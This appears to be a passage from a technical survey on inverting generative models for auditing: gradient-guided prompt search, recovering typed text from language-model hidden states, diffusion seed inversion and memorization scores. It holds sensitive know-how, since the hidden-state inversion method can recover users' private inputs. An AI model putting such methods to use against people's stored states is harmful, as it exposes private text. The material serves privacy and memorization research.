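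Text is much easier. The same test with the language model Llama 3.1 8B recovered 99.5% of the tokens. The few mismatches can arise when a model generates two short tokens that the tokenizer would have merged into one.

Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Developers train image tokenizers to turn an image into tokens and back into a similar image, but not to recover the same tokens when a decoded image is encoded again. Each token also depends on a small patch of the picture, so shifting the picture changes most of them. An auditor who computes a likelihood from re-encoded tokens may therefore be scoring a sequence the model never produced. A photograph has no original token sequence, so an auditor can only check how closely its tokens reproduce it.

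Some newer models make the problem harder by building an image scale by scale. VAR, the model that introduced this approach, first generates a very coarse grid of tokens and then finer and finer ones. The software looks up the codebook vectors for each grid, enlarges the grid to full size, applies a small convolution φ_k, and adds everything up:

f = φ_1(enlarged grid 1) + φ_2(enlarged grid 2) + … + φ_K(enlarged grid K)

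VAR's own encoder greedily picks the nearest codebook vectors for the coarsest grid, subtracts their contribution from f, and continues with what is left. But for a generated image, f also includes the contributions of the finer grids, which distort the first lookup.

A toy example with single numbers shows how this goes wrong. The codebook contains 0, 3 and 4. The model picks 3 for a coarse grid with one cell, and 4 and 0 for a fine grid with two cells. Adding the coarse value to each fine value gives 7 and 3. The greedy method averages these to 5 and picks 4, the nearest entry. That leaves 3 and −1, for which it picks 3 and 0. The result is 7 and 4 instead of 7 and 3, and two of the three tokens are wrong.

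Zhao and colleagues search for all the tokens together. At each position of each grid, they start with a weighted mixture of all codebook vectors, adjust the weights by gradient descent until the sum is as close as possible to f, and keep the entry with the largest weight. They then use the remaining distance to tell VAR's images from ImageNet photographs. The greedy lookup gave a TPR of 0.4% at 1% FPR, while the joint search gave 95.0% and took about 8 seconds per image. Both TPRs rely on an encoder they retrained to undo VAR's decoder. With the original encoder, the joint search's TPR was only 3.5%.

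A search for image tokens bypasses the model's main network, which predicts the tokens, so it can't show what that network learned. A search for a diffusion model's code has the same limitation because it also bypasses the main network.

### The prompt

An auditor can instead hold the sampling procedure fixed and look for a prompt x that makes a language model write the target text y. The usual aim is to minimize

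−ln p(y | x)

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, far too many to try them all. Gradient descent doesn't apply directly, because tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between them.

Gradients can still suggest which tokens to try. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, explain the general approach, on which their own algorithm, ARCA, builds. The software starts with an arbitrary prompt and picks one position. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current token's embedding. Replacing that token with v should change the loss by roughly

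(e_v − e_current) · gradient

where e_v is the embedding of v. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary. Embeddings lie far apart, so the estimates are rough, and the software runs the model on the most promising tokens to compute their true losses. It keeps the best one, moves to another position, and continues until the model produces the target or the budget runs out.

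The search can stop once the target's probability reaches about one half. Every token of the target then has a probability of at least one half, so it is the most likely choice at its position. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it will produce the target.

Prompts found in this way are often gibberish, and a lower loss doesn't make them more meaningful. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, compared several searches on a problem with a known answer. They instructed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. Each search then had to find the instruction from 10,000 of these lists. They proved that with unlimited data the true instruction gives the lowest possible loss and that, under mild conditions, it is the only prompt that does.

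The loss was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the true instruction. GCG, a widely used gradient-guided search, found prompts that made the numbers somewhat likelier, lowering the loss to 0.470, but none of its 20 prompts named the animal. Hu and colleagues' own method, SALVE, first uses ordinary gradient descent to optimize 128 free vectors in place of a prompt. It then has the same model put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. SALVE reached a loss of 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. When Hu and colleagues used the recovered prompts as instructions, the model named the right animal as its favourite 88% of the time with SALVE's prompts, 7% with GCG's and 4% with no prompt.

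Amortized search does most of the work in advance. The auditor trains a second model to propose prompts, and can then invert each new text quickly. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train such a model using only text from the target model. They have the target generate a continuation from each token in its vocabulary, reverse the resulting sequences, and train a new model on them from scratch, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next. They then fine-tune it briefly on prompts paired with the target's responses. Given a response, the new model reads it from the last token to the first and continues backward into the prompt.

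The inverter built by Suhail and colleagues works from one response by the target model. They report that earlier trained inverters need more, with Logit-to-Text requiring the target's full next-token probabilities and Output-to-Prompt requiring about 64 outputs for each hidden prompt.

Many prompts can lead to the same response, so the one an inverter proposes need not be the one somebody used. By Bayes' rule, the inverter should favour a prompt in proportion to

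p(response | prompt) × p(prompt)

where p(prompt) reflects the prompts in the inverter's training data. A convincing proposal may therefore owe more to that data than to the target model. Suhail and colleagues avoid natural text in the main training stage for this reason, though their fine-tuning prompts come from an ordinary dataset and bring some of the influence back. An auditor can at least run each proposed prompt through the target to see whether it gives the response. A failure is harder to interpret, because the defect may lie in the inverter, as Creswell and Bharath warned about GANs.

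There may also be no prompt that produces a given text. With greedy decoding, each prompt gives one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about 10^47 of the roughly 10^94 texts twenty tokens long. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a limit that holds even if the auditor can use arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens. If each vector has d numbers and length at most r, and vectors closer together than ε have the same effect on the network, then prompts of m vectors can reach at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different sequences.

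Success with a short prompt is more informative than success with random draws. A long prompt can contain the target, preceded by an instruction to repeat it. The adversarial compression ratio, a test for memorized text, therefore compares the length of the target with that of the shortest prompt that yields it.

### The hidden states

Almost all current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the hidden state at each position depends on the token there and the tokens before it. The state at the last position determines the model's next-token prediction. Many individual operations inside the network discard information, so one might expect different prompts to sometimes produce the same state.

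Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final state for prompt s when the network has weights θ. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The network consists of smooth operations, so h is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through to the final state. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the end.

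Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't reduce the region's volume to zero, except from a set of starting points that itself has no volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all of them at once. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

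The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round, and two states could differ by too little to be useful. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, compared with their collision threshold of one millionth. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs with Gemma 3 1B, and again none collided. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the states to 8 bits.

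If every text has its own states, the states should be enough to recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT to do this. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. It starts at the first position, where the state depends on only one token, and tries tokens until one reproduces the state. It keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the text is "a b", SIPIT needs at most three trials to find "a" and three more to find "b".

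Recovering a text of T tokens thus takes at most T times as many trials as there are tokens in the vocabulary. For a 20-token text and GPT-2, that is about a million trials, compared with 10^94 possible texts. The method uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It tolerates errors in the states as long as they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the smallest GPT-2 model, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested SIPIT on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. The researchers have no efficient algorithm for recovering a text from its last state alone, although the theorem implies that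 this state identifies the text.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a more gradual search on the same GPT-2 model. At each position, they adjust a free vector until it reproduces the hidden state there, then look up the nearest real tokens and test them. With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, this fully recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They attribute the improvement to the longer candidate list, but the extra steps must have helped too, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list recovered 84% in a separate test. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster.

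The slower method failed mostly on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. It recovered names and digits almost perfectly. Its failures are easy to detect without knowing the original text, by running the chosen tokens through the model. Correct tokens reproduce the states almost exactly, and the error jumps at the first wrong token. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error of failed recoveries was about ten orders of magnitude larger than that of successful ones.

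Under the theorem, every text has its own hidden states, but most possible states don't correspond to any text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states directly, almost surely creates states that no prompt can produce. A prompt may still produce the same behaviour through other states, so steering a model into a behaviour doesn't show whether a user could cause it by prompting.

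These results matter most for privacy. Some systems run the first layers of a model on a user's device and send the hidden states to a server, and others store the states for reuse. Anyone with those states and the model's weights can recover what the user typed. Nikolaou and colleagues treat whether a model's weights contain personal data from training as a separate question, which their theorem doesn't address.

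Recovering a text with SIPIT does not show that the model learned it. The theorem holds for random weights, before any training. In the GPT-2 test, ten of the 100 prompts were random strings of tokens, and SIPIT recovered them as exactly as it recovered the sentences. Training also does not leave behind hidden states for an auditor to invert. To get the states for a suspected training text, the auditor has to feed that text to the model, so SIPIT only returns the text the auditor supplied.

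## What a good reconstruction proves: familiar data, foreign data and untrained models

With diffusion models, as with SIPIT, an accurate search can recover things that the model never learned. A model trained only on images of dogs will reproduce a church, and the error may be no larger than for a dog. Evidence about training therefore has to come from something other than the accuracy of a single reconstruction, such as the seed or a comparison with other images.

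### Why every image has a seed

When a network's predictions change smoothly and the sampler adds no randomness, exactly one path runs through each point in the limit of small steps. Different seeds therefore give different images, and an auditor can follow any image's path back to the seed at its noisy end. This holds whatever the training data, so even the church has a seed in the model trained on dogs.

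In Stable Diffusion the argument applies to codes, so the autoencoder's losses remain.

An example with a single number shows how little the reconstruction error can reveal. Let the training data come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let the network learn it perfectly. After mixing with noise, the data at step t have variance v_t = a_t · s² + 1 − a_t, and the best possible noise prediction is

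ε̂(z_t, t) = √(1 − a_t) · z_t / v_t

With this prediction, the ratio z_t / √v_t stays the same along the whole path. The variance is s² at the clean end and 1 at the noisy end, so the seed of a data point x is

z_T = x / s

A point at s has a seed of 1, and a point at 10s has a seed of 10. Generation multiplies each seed by s and returns both points exactly. DDIM with a few coarse steps is inexact, but each step multiplies the number by a constant, so both reconstructions are off by the same percentage.

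The seeds, however, are very different. The log-density of a standard Gaussian at z is −z²/2 plus a constant, so a seed of 10 lies 50 nats (units of natural logarithm) below the peak. The density there is lower by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, and a random draw lands that far from zero about once in 7 × 10^22 tries. Nobody using the model normally would ever see the point at 10s. The seed of 1 is ordinary, which means that the model readily produces numbers like s. It would do so whether or not it had seen s itself, so an ordinary seed doesn't mean that s was in the training data.

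GANs are different because their latents are much smaller than their outputs. A generator that turns 512 numbers into a picture with millions of colour values can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Most pictures therefore have no exact latent, and a large error can be informative. In *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation*, Gabbay and Hoshen (2019) give three conditions for reconstruction error to show whether an image resembles the training data. Every image of the kind the generator was trained on must have an input that produces it, every valid input must produce an image of that kind, and the search must find the input in a reasonable time. They note that if some valid inputs produce other kinds of image, foreign images can also have small errors. An exact diffusion sampler has this problem in an extreme form unless the auditor rejects atypical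 seeds.

### Foreign images in practice

Gabbay and Hoshen tested StyleGAN, then a new kind of face generator, in which a small network turns random input into a style code that goes into every layer of the image network. Their StyleGAN had trained on portraits from Flickr. They used it to reconstruct 100 pictures from CelebA-HQ, a separate collection of celebrity faces, and measured the error with LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference for which lower is better. StyleGAN scored 0.345, while two older GANs that had trained on CelebA-HQ scored 0.599 and 0.654. An auditor who treated the lowest error as evidence of training on CelebA-HQ would therefore have picked the only generator of the three that had not trained on it.

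The choice of input mattered too. The score of 0.345 came from searching for a separate style code for each layer, which the model never receives in normal use. Searching for a single code for all layers gave 0.398, and searching for the random input itself gave 0.842. Perhaps ordinary inputs don't produce those faces, or perhaps the search got stuck in the eight extra layers between the random input and the style code.

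Diffusion models can reproduce images much more foreign than a second set of faces. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that describes an image in two parts. An encoder writes the general content into 512 numbers, and running DDIM backwards gives a noise map for everything else. For an ordinary face, replacing the noise map with fresh noise changes only details such as strands of hair. When a model trained on faces was given a horse, the reconstruction looked close to the original, but the noise map did not look like Gaussian noise and showed details of the horse. Shifting a face sideways, away from the position used in training, also left visible traces in the noise map. The paper shows these results as pictures, without error values.

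Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, supplied figures for a similar test. Their model worked directly on pixels and had trained only on dog faces. They inverted and regenerated several kinds of image with DDIM:

| Images | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
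| Galaxies | 0.067 |
| Simulated radiation from interstellar dust | 0.077 |

The model reproduced bedrooms and galaxies slightly more accurately than dogs. Creswell and Bharath had found in 2016 that a small GAN could draw characters from unfamiliar alphabets, but those characters were still handwritten, like those it was trained on.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that foreign seeds don't turn up in normal use. A fresh draw from the standard Gaussian always gave a dog. When they fitted a Gaussian to the foreign seeds and drew from it to make new foreign images, the results often slid back towards dogs. The method that worked stayed close to seeds they had already recovered, and rejected about 84% of its initial candidates. Increasing the randomness during generation also gradually turned a human face into a dog. An auditor could use this as a test by regenerating an image with some added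 noise and checking whether it keeps its subject. A familiar subject should survive better than a foreign one.

New combinations of familiar things fall between familiar and foreign data. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on computer-made pictures of animals in various settings, leaving out some of the pairings. A simple classifier applied to the encoder's output named all the animals and the setting correctly in 99.9% of pictures with familiar pairings, but in only 7.9% of pictures with new ones. Accuracy rose when they retrained the encoder on new combinations generated by the decoder, and rose further when they searched for the latent with which the decoder best reproduced each picture. The decoder could evidently represent pairings missing from its training data. A model that reproduces a penguin in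 a desert may therefore have seen only penguins in snow and camels in deserts. The encoder's failures also support Creswell and Bharath's warning about trained inverters.

### What a seed's likelihood leaves out

In the example with a single number, the seed's density separated the ordinary point from the extraordinary one. It is much less useful for a real seed. For d numbers, the Gaussian log-likelihood is

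ln p(z) = −‖z‖² / 2 − (d / 2) · ln 2π

so it depends only on the seed's length. An auditor could take an ordinary seed and sort its numbers from smallest to largest, and the likelihood would stay exactly the same. A seed for Stable Diffusion in which all 16,384 numbers equal 1 has a length of exactly 128, which is the most ordinary length possible.

The test also misses less obvious structure. If someone draws 8,192 random numbers and writes each one twice, in neighbouring positions, the resulting seed has a length between 126 and 130 about 95% of the time, almost as often as a genuine seed. Foreign images tend to leave this kind of structure. For example, if a model has learned that two pixels vary independently, but they are always equal in the foreign images, the corresponding seed numbers will be equal too. Each number may look like an ordinary Gaussian draw, but independent draws would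 not keep coming out equal.

Zhu and colleagues compared recovered seeds using several geometric measurements. Each seed had 196,608 numbers, and two ordinary draws of that size lie about 627 apart. Pairs of dog seeds were 607 apart on average, while pairs of foreign seeds were 609 to 612 apart, so by this measure the foreign seeds looked slightly more typical than the familiar ones. The angle between two seeds, seen from the origin, should be very close to 90 degrees. It averaged 89.7 for dogs, faces and churches, 89.1 for galaxies and 87.6 for the simulated images. With this many numbers, the angle between two independent draws differs from 90 degrees by more than half a degree in only about one pair in 10,000, so the galaxy and simulation seeds must have had something in common.

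A linear classifier trained on examples of both kinds of seed told dog seeds from foreign ones with 97% accuracy for human faces and 99% to 100% for everything else. Faces may have been hardest because they look most like dogs. These results need careful interpretation because recovered seeds can retain traces of the image. Such a classifier might also separate the seeds of white dogs from those of black dogs, even though both would be familiar to the model.

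Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian seeds from any image, but it doesn't cover inversion, because their lemma is about adding fresh Gaussian noise to an image and inversion adds none. In the example with a single number, foreign data with ten times the usual spread would give seeds with a spread of 10 instead of 1. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real inverted seeds are only approximately Gaussian and keep faint traces of the image.

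Looking for those traces directly, for instance by measuring correlations between neighbouring numbers, would help only partly, because imperfect inversion leaves traces of familiar images too. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated images from known seeds with seven diffusion models, inverted them with DDIM, and compared the recovered seeds with the originals. They divided the seeds into patches of 8 by 8 positions and averaged the 20 strongest correlations within a patch. The original noise scored about 0.04 in every model. The recovered seeds scored 0.16 in SDXL and 0.50 in DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels, but only 0.045 in a model for faces. A fixed threshold would therefore flag many of a model's own images as foreign.

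The values in the recovered seeds were also too small, especially where the image was plain, such as a clear sky. In SDXL their standard deviation was 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, instead of 1. An SDXL seed has 65,536 numbers, and an ordinary one has a length between about 254 and 258. A seed with a standard deviation of 0.96 throughout and a mean near 0 would have a length of 246. A strict length test would therefore reject seeds recovered from SDXL's own pictures, even though it would accept a seed made entirely of ones.

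Staniszewski and colleagues trace the fault to the first tenth of the inversion steps, where the substitution that DDIM inversion makes is least accurate for plain areas. They replace those steps with real added noise, which makes the seeds less correlated without harming the reconstruction. This is useful for editing, but it could mislead an auditor, because the noise would also hide traces of a foreign image. A better control is to take some of the model's own outputs with about as much plain area as the target, invert them by the same procedure, and check whether the target's seed is more unusual than theirs.

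The leftover structure can also affect what the model generates next. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) reports that seeds from inverted sketches differed from both standard Gaussian noise and the seeds of real photographs. It also shows an example in which a sketch's seed, paired with a prompt for a photo, still produced an image that looked like a sketch. The search had evidently put some of the target's style into the seed.

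### Training images and similar images

Even a perfectly typical seed shows at most that the model readily produces images of this kind. To find out whether it stored a particular image, the auditor needs matched controls, like the held-out faces that Webster and colleagues used. They compared the errors on training and held-out faces with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions and computes the probability (p-value) that chance alone would produce one at least that large. They took a p-value below 1% as evidence of memorization.

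DCGAN and PGGAN in the table are ordinary GANs. GLO (Generative Latent Optimization) ties each training image to its own latent.

| Generator | Training faces | Median error, training | Median error, held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.94 |
| PGGAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | near 0 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
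| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.21 |

GLO's gap at 8,192 faces was small but still far too large to be due to chance, and the test stopped finding a gap only at 26,000. Webster and colleagues repeated the test on parts of the face, using PGGAN, and found no significant gap for eyes (p = 0.05) or mouths (p = 0.69).

Absolute errors would have misled an auditor. The largest GLO generator reproduced faces it had never seen with an error of 0.0044, while PGGAN's error on its own training faces was 0.0331, more than seven times as large, because GLO was a more flexible target for the search. GLO also reproduced slightly distorted faces almost as well as normal ones, while PGGAN's error rose from 0.033 to 0.047. Errors from different generators are therefore not comparable, and the evidence is the difference between training and held-out images within one generator.

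A generator could memorize ten faces out of 26,000 without creating a gap that the median or the test would reveal. Webster and colleagues noticed that a GAN trained on pictures of towers generated recognizable Eiffel Towers, and warned that such models could leak information about particular objects.

Search failures can also obscure a comparison. For one GAN, the search found plausible reconstructions of only 68% of the training faces from a single starting point, but 98% with ten random starting points. For a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, it never exactly reproduced even the model's own outputs, and the analysis excluded such generators. Testing the search on a model's own outputs first is a useful check, because a solution certainly exists.

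### Why simple images reconstruct well

Held-out images make a fair control only if they are about as complex as the target. A plain image is easy to reproduce in almost any model, partly because of how PSNR works. If the pixel values in a photograph of fog have a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a blank grey rectangle of the same average brightness would have a mean squared error of 0.0025, and so a PSNR of 26 decibels. That exceeds the 25 decibels that Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality. For a fine black-and-white checkerboard, a grey rectangle would score only 6 decibels.

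Simple images also take fewer values to describe. If a picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of flat squares measuring 8 by 8 pixels, 12,288 values describe it completely, and Stable Diffusion's latent code can in principle hold more than that. A picture of random static has no such short description, so the autoencoder has to discard most of it.

Simple images can also have ordinary-looking seeds. The earlier Gaussian example can be extended to pictures with two features, overall brightness with a standard deviation of 10 and fine detail with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model divides each feature by its standard deviation to get the seed. A foreign picture with brightness 8 and detail 0.05 has seed values of 0.8 and 0.5, which are typical, while static with detail 5 has a seed value of 50 for detail. Photographs of nearly every subject vary much more between broad areas of light and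 dark than between neighbouring pixels. Because subjects share this pattern, a model trained on one can give a moderate seed to a smooth picture of another.

With thousands of fine-detail features, a nearly blank picture has thousands of seed values close to 0. This makes its seed too short to be typical, but an auditor who ranked images by likelihood would still put blank pictures at the top.

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the error was lowest for galaxies, which usually appear against a plain dark sky. Familiarity can't explain this result, because the dog model was not trained on galaxies. The images may be easier to reconstruct because they are simple. To reduce this confound, an auditor can choose control images with a similar amount of detail, for example by matching compressed file sizes.

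### How much of the target the search supplies

The size of an input limits how much information about the target a search can store in it. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. The table below compares inputs to an early Stable Diffusion model, allowing 16 bits for each adjustable number.

| Input | Adjustable parts | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number seed typed by a user | One 32-bit number | 4 bytes |
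| Short prompt | 10 tokens | About 20 bytes |
| Full seed | 16,384 numbers | 33 kilobytes |
| Prompt embedding | 59,136 numbers | 118 kilobytes |
| Null-text inversion over 50 steps | 2,956,800 numbers | 5.9 megabytes |

The uncompressed picture is 786 kilobytes. The data that null-text inversion stores could therefore hold the whole picture seven times, while a short prompt can hold almost none of it. If ten words and a whole-number seed produce a close copy of a detailed photograph, nearly all the detail must have come from the model. A full seed, however, is large enough to hold a compressed version of many photographs.

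Requiring the seed to be typical rules out bizarre seeds, but one that passes every statistical test can still contain plenty of information about the target. If the network responds to changes of 0.1 in each of the seed's numbers, ordinary Gaussian draws can carry about 5.4 bits per number, or 11 kilobytes in all.

These are upper limits, and a search may fall far short of them. The place where an input enters the network can matter more than its size. In Gabbay and Hoshen's StyleGAN test, the random input and the shared style code each had 512 numbers, but the error was 0.842 with the random input and 0.398 with the style code. Using a separate code for each of the 18 layers multiplied the adjustable numbers by 18 but lowered the error only to 0.345.

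A copy of the target found by blind sampling is much stronger evidence of what the model learned than an equally good copy found by optimizing the seed. Suppose an auditor draws a million seeds without looking at the target and keeps the one whose output comes closest. Identifying one seed out of a million takes 20 bits, so the selection can add at most 20 bits of information about the target. Gradient descent uses the target at every step and has no such low limit.

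Another way to limit the search is to hide part of the target from it. Webster and colleagues covered part of a face and searched for a PGGAN latent that matched the rest, so nothing the generator drew in the covered area could have come from the hidden pixels. The generator filled the gap with a plausible face in the right pose, but the face was someone else's, even when the original had been in the training set. They got the same result when they gave the search only the face shrunk by a factor of 64. The generator had learned what faces look like, but this test gave no sign that it had stored those particular people.

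### Searches on untrained networks

A direct way to measure how much the search contributes to a reconstruction is to run it on an untrained network. This test is needed for searches other than EDICT and O-BELM, which reverse exactly whatever the network's weights are.

Deep Image Prior, introduced in 2018, comes close to such a control for images. It starts with a randomly initialized network and a fixed random latent, and adjusts the network's weights until the output matches a single damaged picture. According to Gabbay and Hoshen, it does well at removing noise, sharpening blurred pictures and increasing resolution, but fails at tasks that require knowledge of a particular kind of image. Webster and colleagues similarly say that, by design, it can't fill in large missing parts of a face. The network's structure and the search can therefore produce convincing detail without training on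 other pictures, but they can't fill in an eye that is missing from the damaged picture. Since Deep Image Prior adjusts the weights, it is only an indirect control for a search that keeps them fixed and varies the latent.

For language models, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran the control directly. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences, and a set of facts such as where people were born. Researchers had been searching for prompts that drew more correct answers from BERT, and had treated the score as a minimum for how much it knew. For each type of fact, the search used a set of example facts and then faced a test on different ones. Zhong and colleagues compared searches over words with searches over free vectors, and repeated both on a BERT with random weights:

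| Prompt | Correct, trained BERT | Correct, random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 30.6% | Not tested |
| Words found by search | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Free vectors found by search | 50.8% | 19.9% |

The random BERT contained no facts, so its 19.9% came from the examples used in the search. Nearly all of its correct answers were the most common answer for that type of fact. Answering "French" for everybody's native language was right 60% of the time, and answering "Antarctica" for every continent was right 72% of the time.

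To see how much of the improvement would remain, Zhong and colleagues set aside the 10,546 of 34,039 test facts that a model without BERT's prior knowledge could predict from the examples. On the full set, optimized vectors raised the score from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. On the harder facts that remained, they raised it from 24.3% to 33.0%. The vectors did draw out more of what BERT had learned, but the gain was only about half as large as on the full set.

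An ordinary inversion gives the search even more help, because the auditor supplies the target itself. Zhong and colleagues never gave their search the answers to the test questions.

The search for word prompts also exploited the examples when run on the trained BERT, even though the table shows that word prompts got nothing from the random one. For six types of fact, the search found strings of words that made BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One such string made it answer "bishop" for every person in the test, whatever office they had held. Just changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

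Zhong and colleagues suggest that random networks are harder to search, so testing on them can understate how much a search learns from its training examples. When they randomized only BERT's word embeddings and left the other layers trained, word prompts again produced some common answers, including the correct continent 57.5% of the time. An auditor who recovers nothing from a fully random network should therefore also test a partly trained one before attributing everything recovered from the trained model to its knowledge.

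## Finding memorized images

For every image, there is a seed from which a diffusion model will produce it, so finding that seed does not show that the model memorized the image. But with certain captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces almost the same picture from any seed, a copy of the training image that had that caption. Memorized images therefore differ from others in how many seeds produce them, or in how little searching it takes to generate them.

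Anyone who has the caption can expose the copy without inversion by generating a few pictures. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects it while the picture is still forming. The method measures how far the code moves at each denoising step and compares that with the normal range from about 50 ordinary generations. Memorized prompts push the code outside that range, and the test reached an AUC above 0.999 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

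Captions also provide the ground truth for most of the experiments below. In 2023, Ryan Webster published 500 prompts that seemed to make the model reproduce training images. Kim and No (2026) warn in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that some of these prompts work only with particular seeds, and some produce a different training image from the intended one. Only 86 reliably produce a near-identical copy.

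Inversion is for cases where an image's caption is unknown or no longer works. A photographer may want to know whether a model has stored a picture but not know what caption it had in training. After a developer tries to remove an image from a model, the caption may stop producing it even though other inputs still do.

### Measuring how many seeds lead to an image

Ma and colleagues designed InvMM, their measure based on a distribution of seeds, to work from the image alone. For each number in the seed, the search fits a Gaussian with its own mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Calling the fitted distribution q and the prior p, the aim is to

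minimize KL(q ‖ p), subject to S(q) = 1

S(q) is the probability that a seed drawn from q gives a copy of the target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from p and is 0 only if they are identical. A picture counts as a copy if its SSCD vector lies within a distance of 1 from the target's, which for vectors of length 1 means an SSCD score of at least 0.5. With Gaussians, the divergence has a simple formula, and this is the memorization score:

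score = ½ · Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − ln σ_i² − 1)

Low scores mean heavy memorization. If the model produced the target from every seed, q could equal the prior and the score would be 0. For a seed of 16,384 numbers, shifting every mean to 0.1 gives a score of 82, and halving every standard deviation gives about 5,200. If the search can only find seeds very close to a single ordinary one, with standard deviations of 0.01, the score is about 75,000. This is what happens with an image that merely has a seed, as every image does.

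The score also limits how rare the successful seeds can be. If every draw from q gives a copy, then at least a share e^(−score) of ordinary seeds must give one. For a score of 4.6, that is at least 1% of seeds, while for a score of 82 the lower bound is close to zero. The true share may be much larger, because the successful seeds may form a shape that independent Gaussians fit badly. Ma and colleagues report many signs of this.

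Computing S(q) exactly is impractical, so the search minimizes a substitute. It draws noise from q, mixes it into the target at a random step, has the network guess the clean image, and measures the squared error of that guess. The search then minimizes

error + λ · KL(q ‖ p)

The weight λ sets how strongly the search is held near the prior. Gradient descent can't be used to set λ, because lowering λ always lowers the total, so λ would shrink to 0. InvMM starts with λ = 1 and raises it slowly. Every 10 or 50 rounds, depending on the dataset, it checks the error and halves λ if the error has stopped falling. The search ends when all the test draws from q give copies. If that hasn't happened after 2,000 rounds, the score is infinite.

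Ma and colleagues tested the score on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They generated a million pictures, found copies of 99 training images among them, and tried to tell those 99 from 1,000 other training images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used 76 memorized images from Webster's work and 50 random training images. They compared the score with the training loss, which is the network's average error when it predicts noise added to the image.

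| Model | Test | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model | Training loss | 0.981 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 model | InvMM | 0.997 | 0.899 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Training loss, with captions | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | InvMM, with captions | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | InvMM, without captions | 0.994 | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, InvMM detected 89 of the 99 copied images, while the training loss detected 41. The comparison favours InvMM somewhat, because SSCD works poorly on such small pictures and Ma and colleagues corrected some of InvMM's results by hand. On Stable Diffusion, the task was trivial for both tests with captions, but InvMM still detected 64 of the 76 images without them. With only 50 random images for comparison, a 1% false-positive rate means no false alarms, and zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

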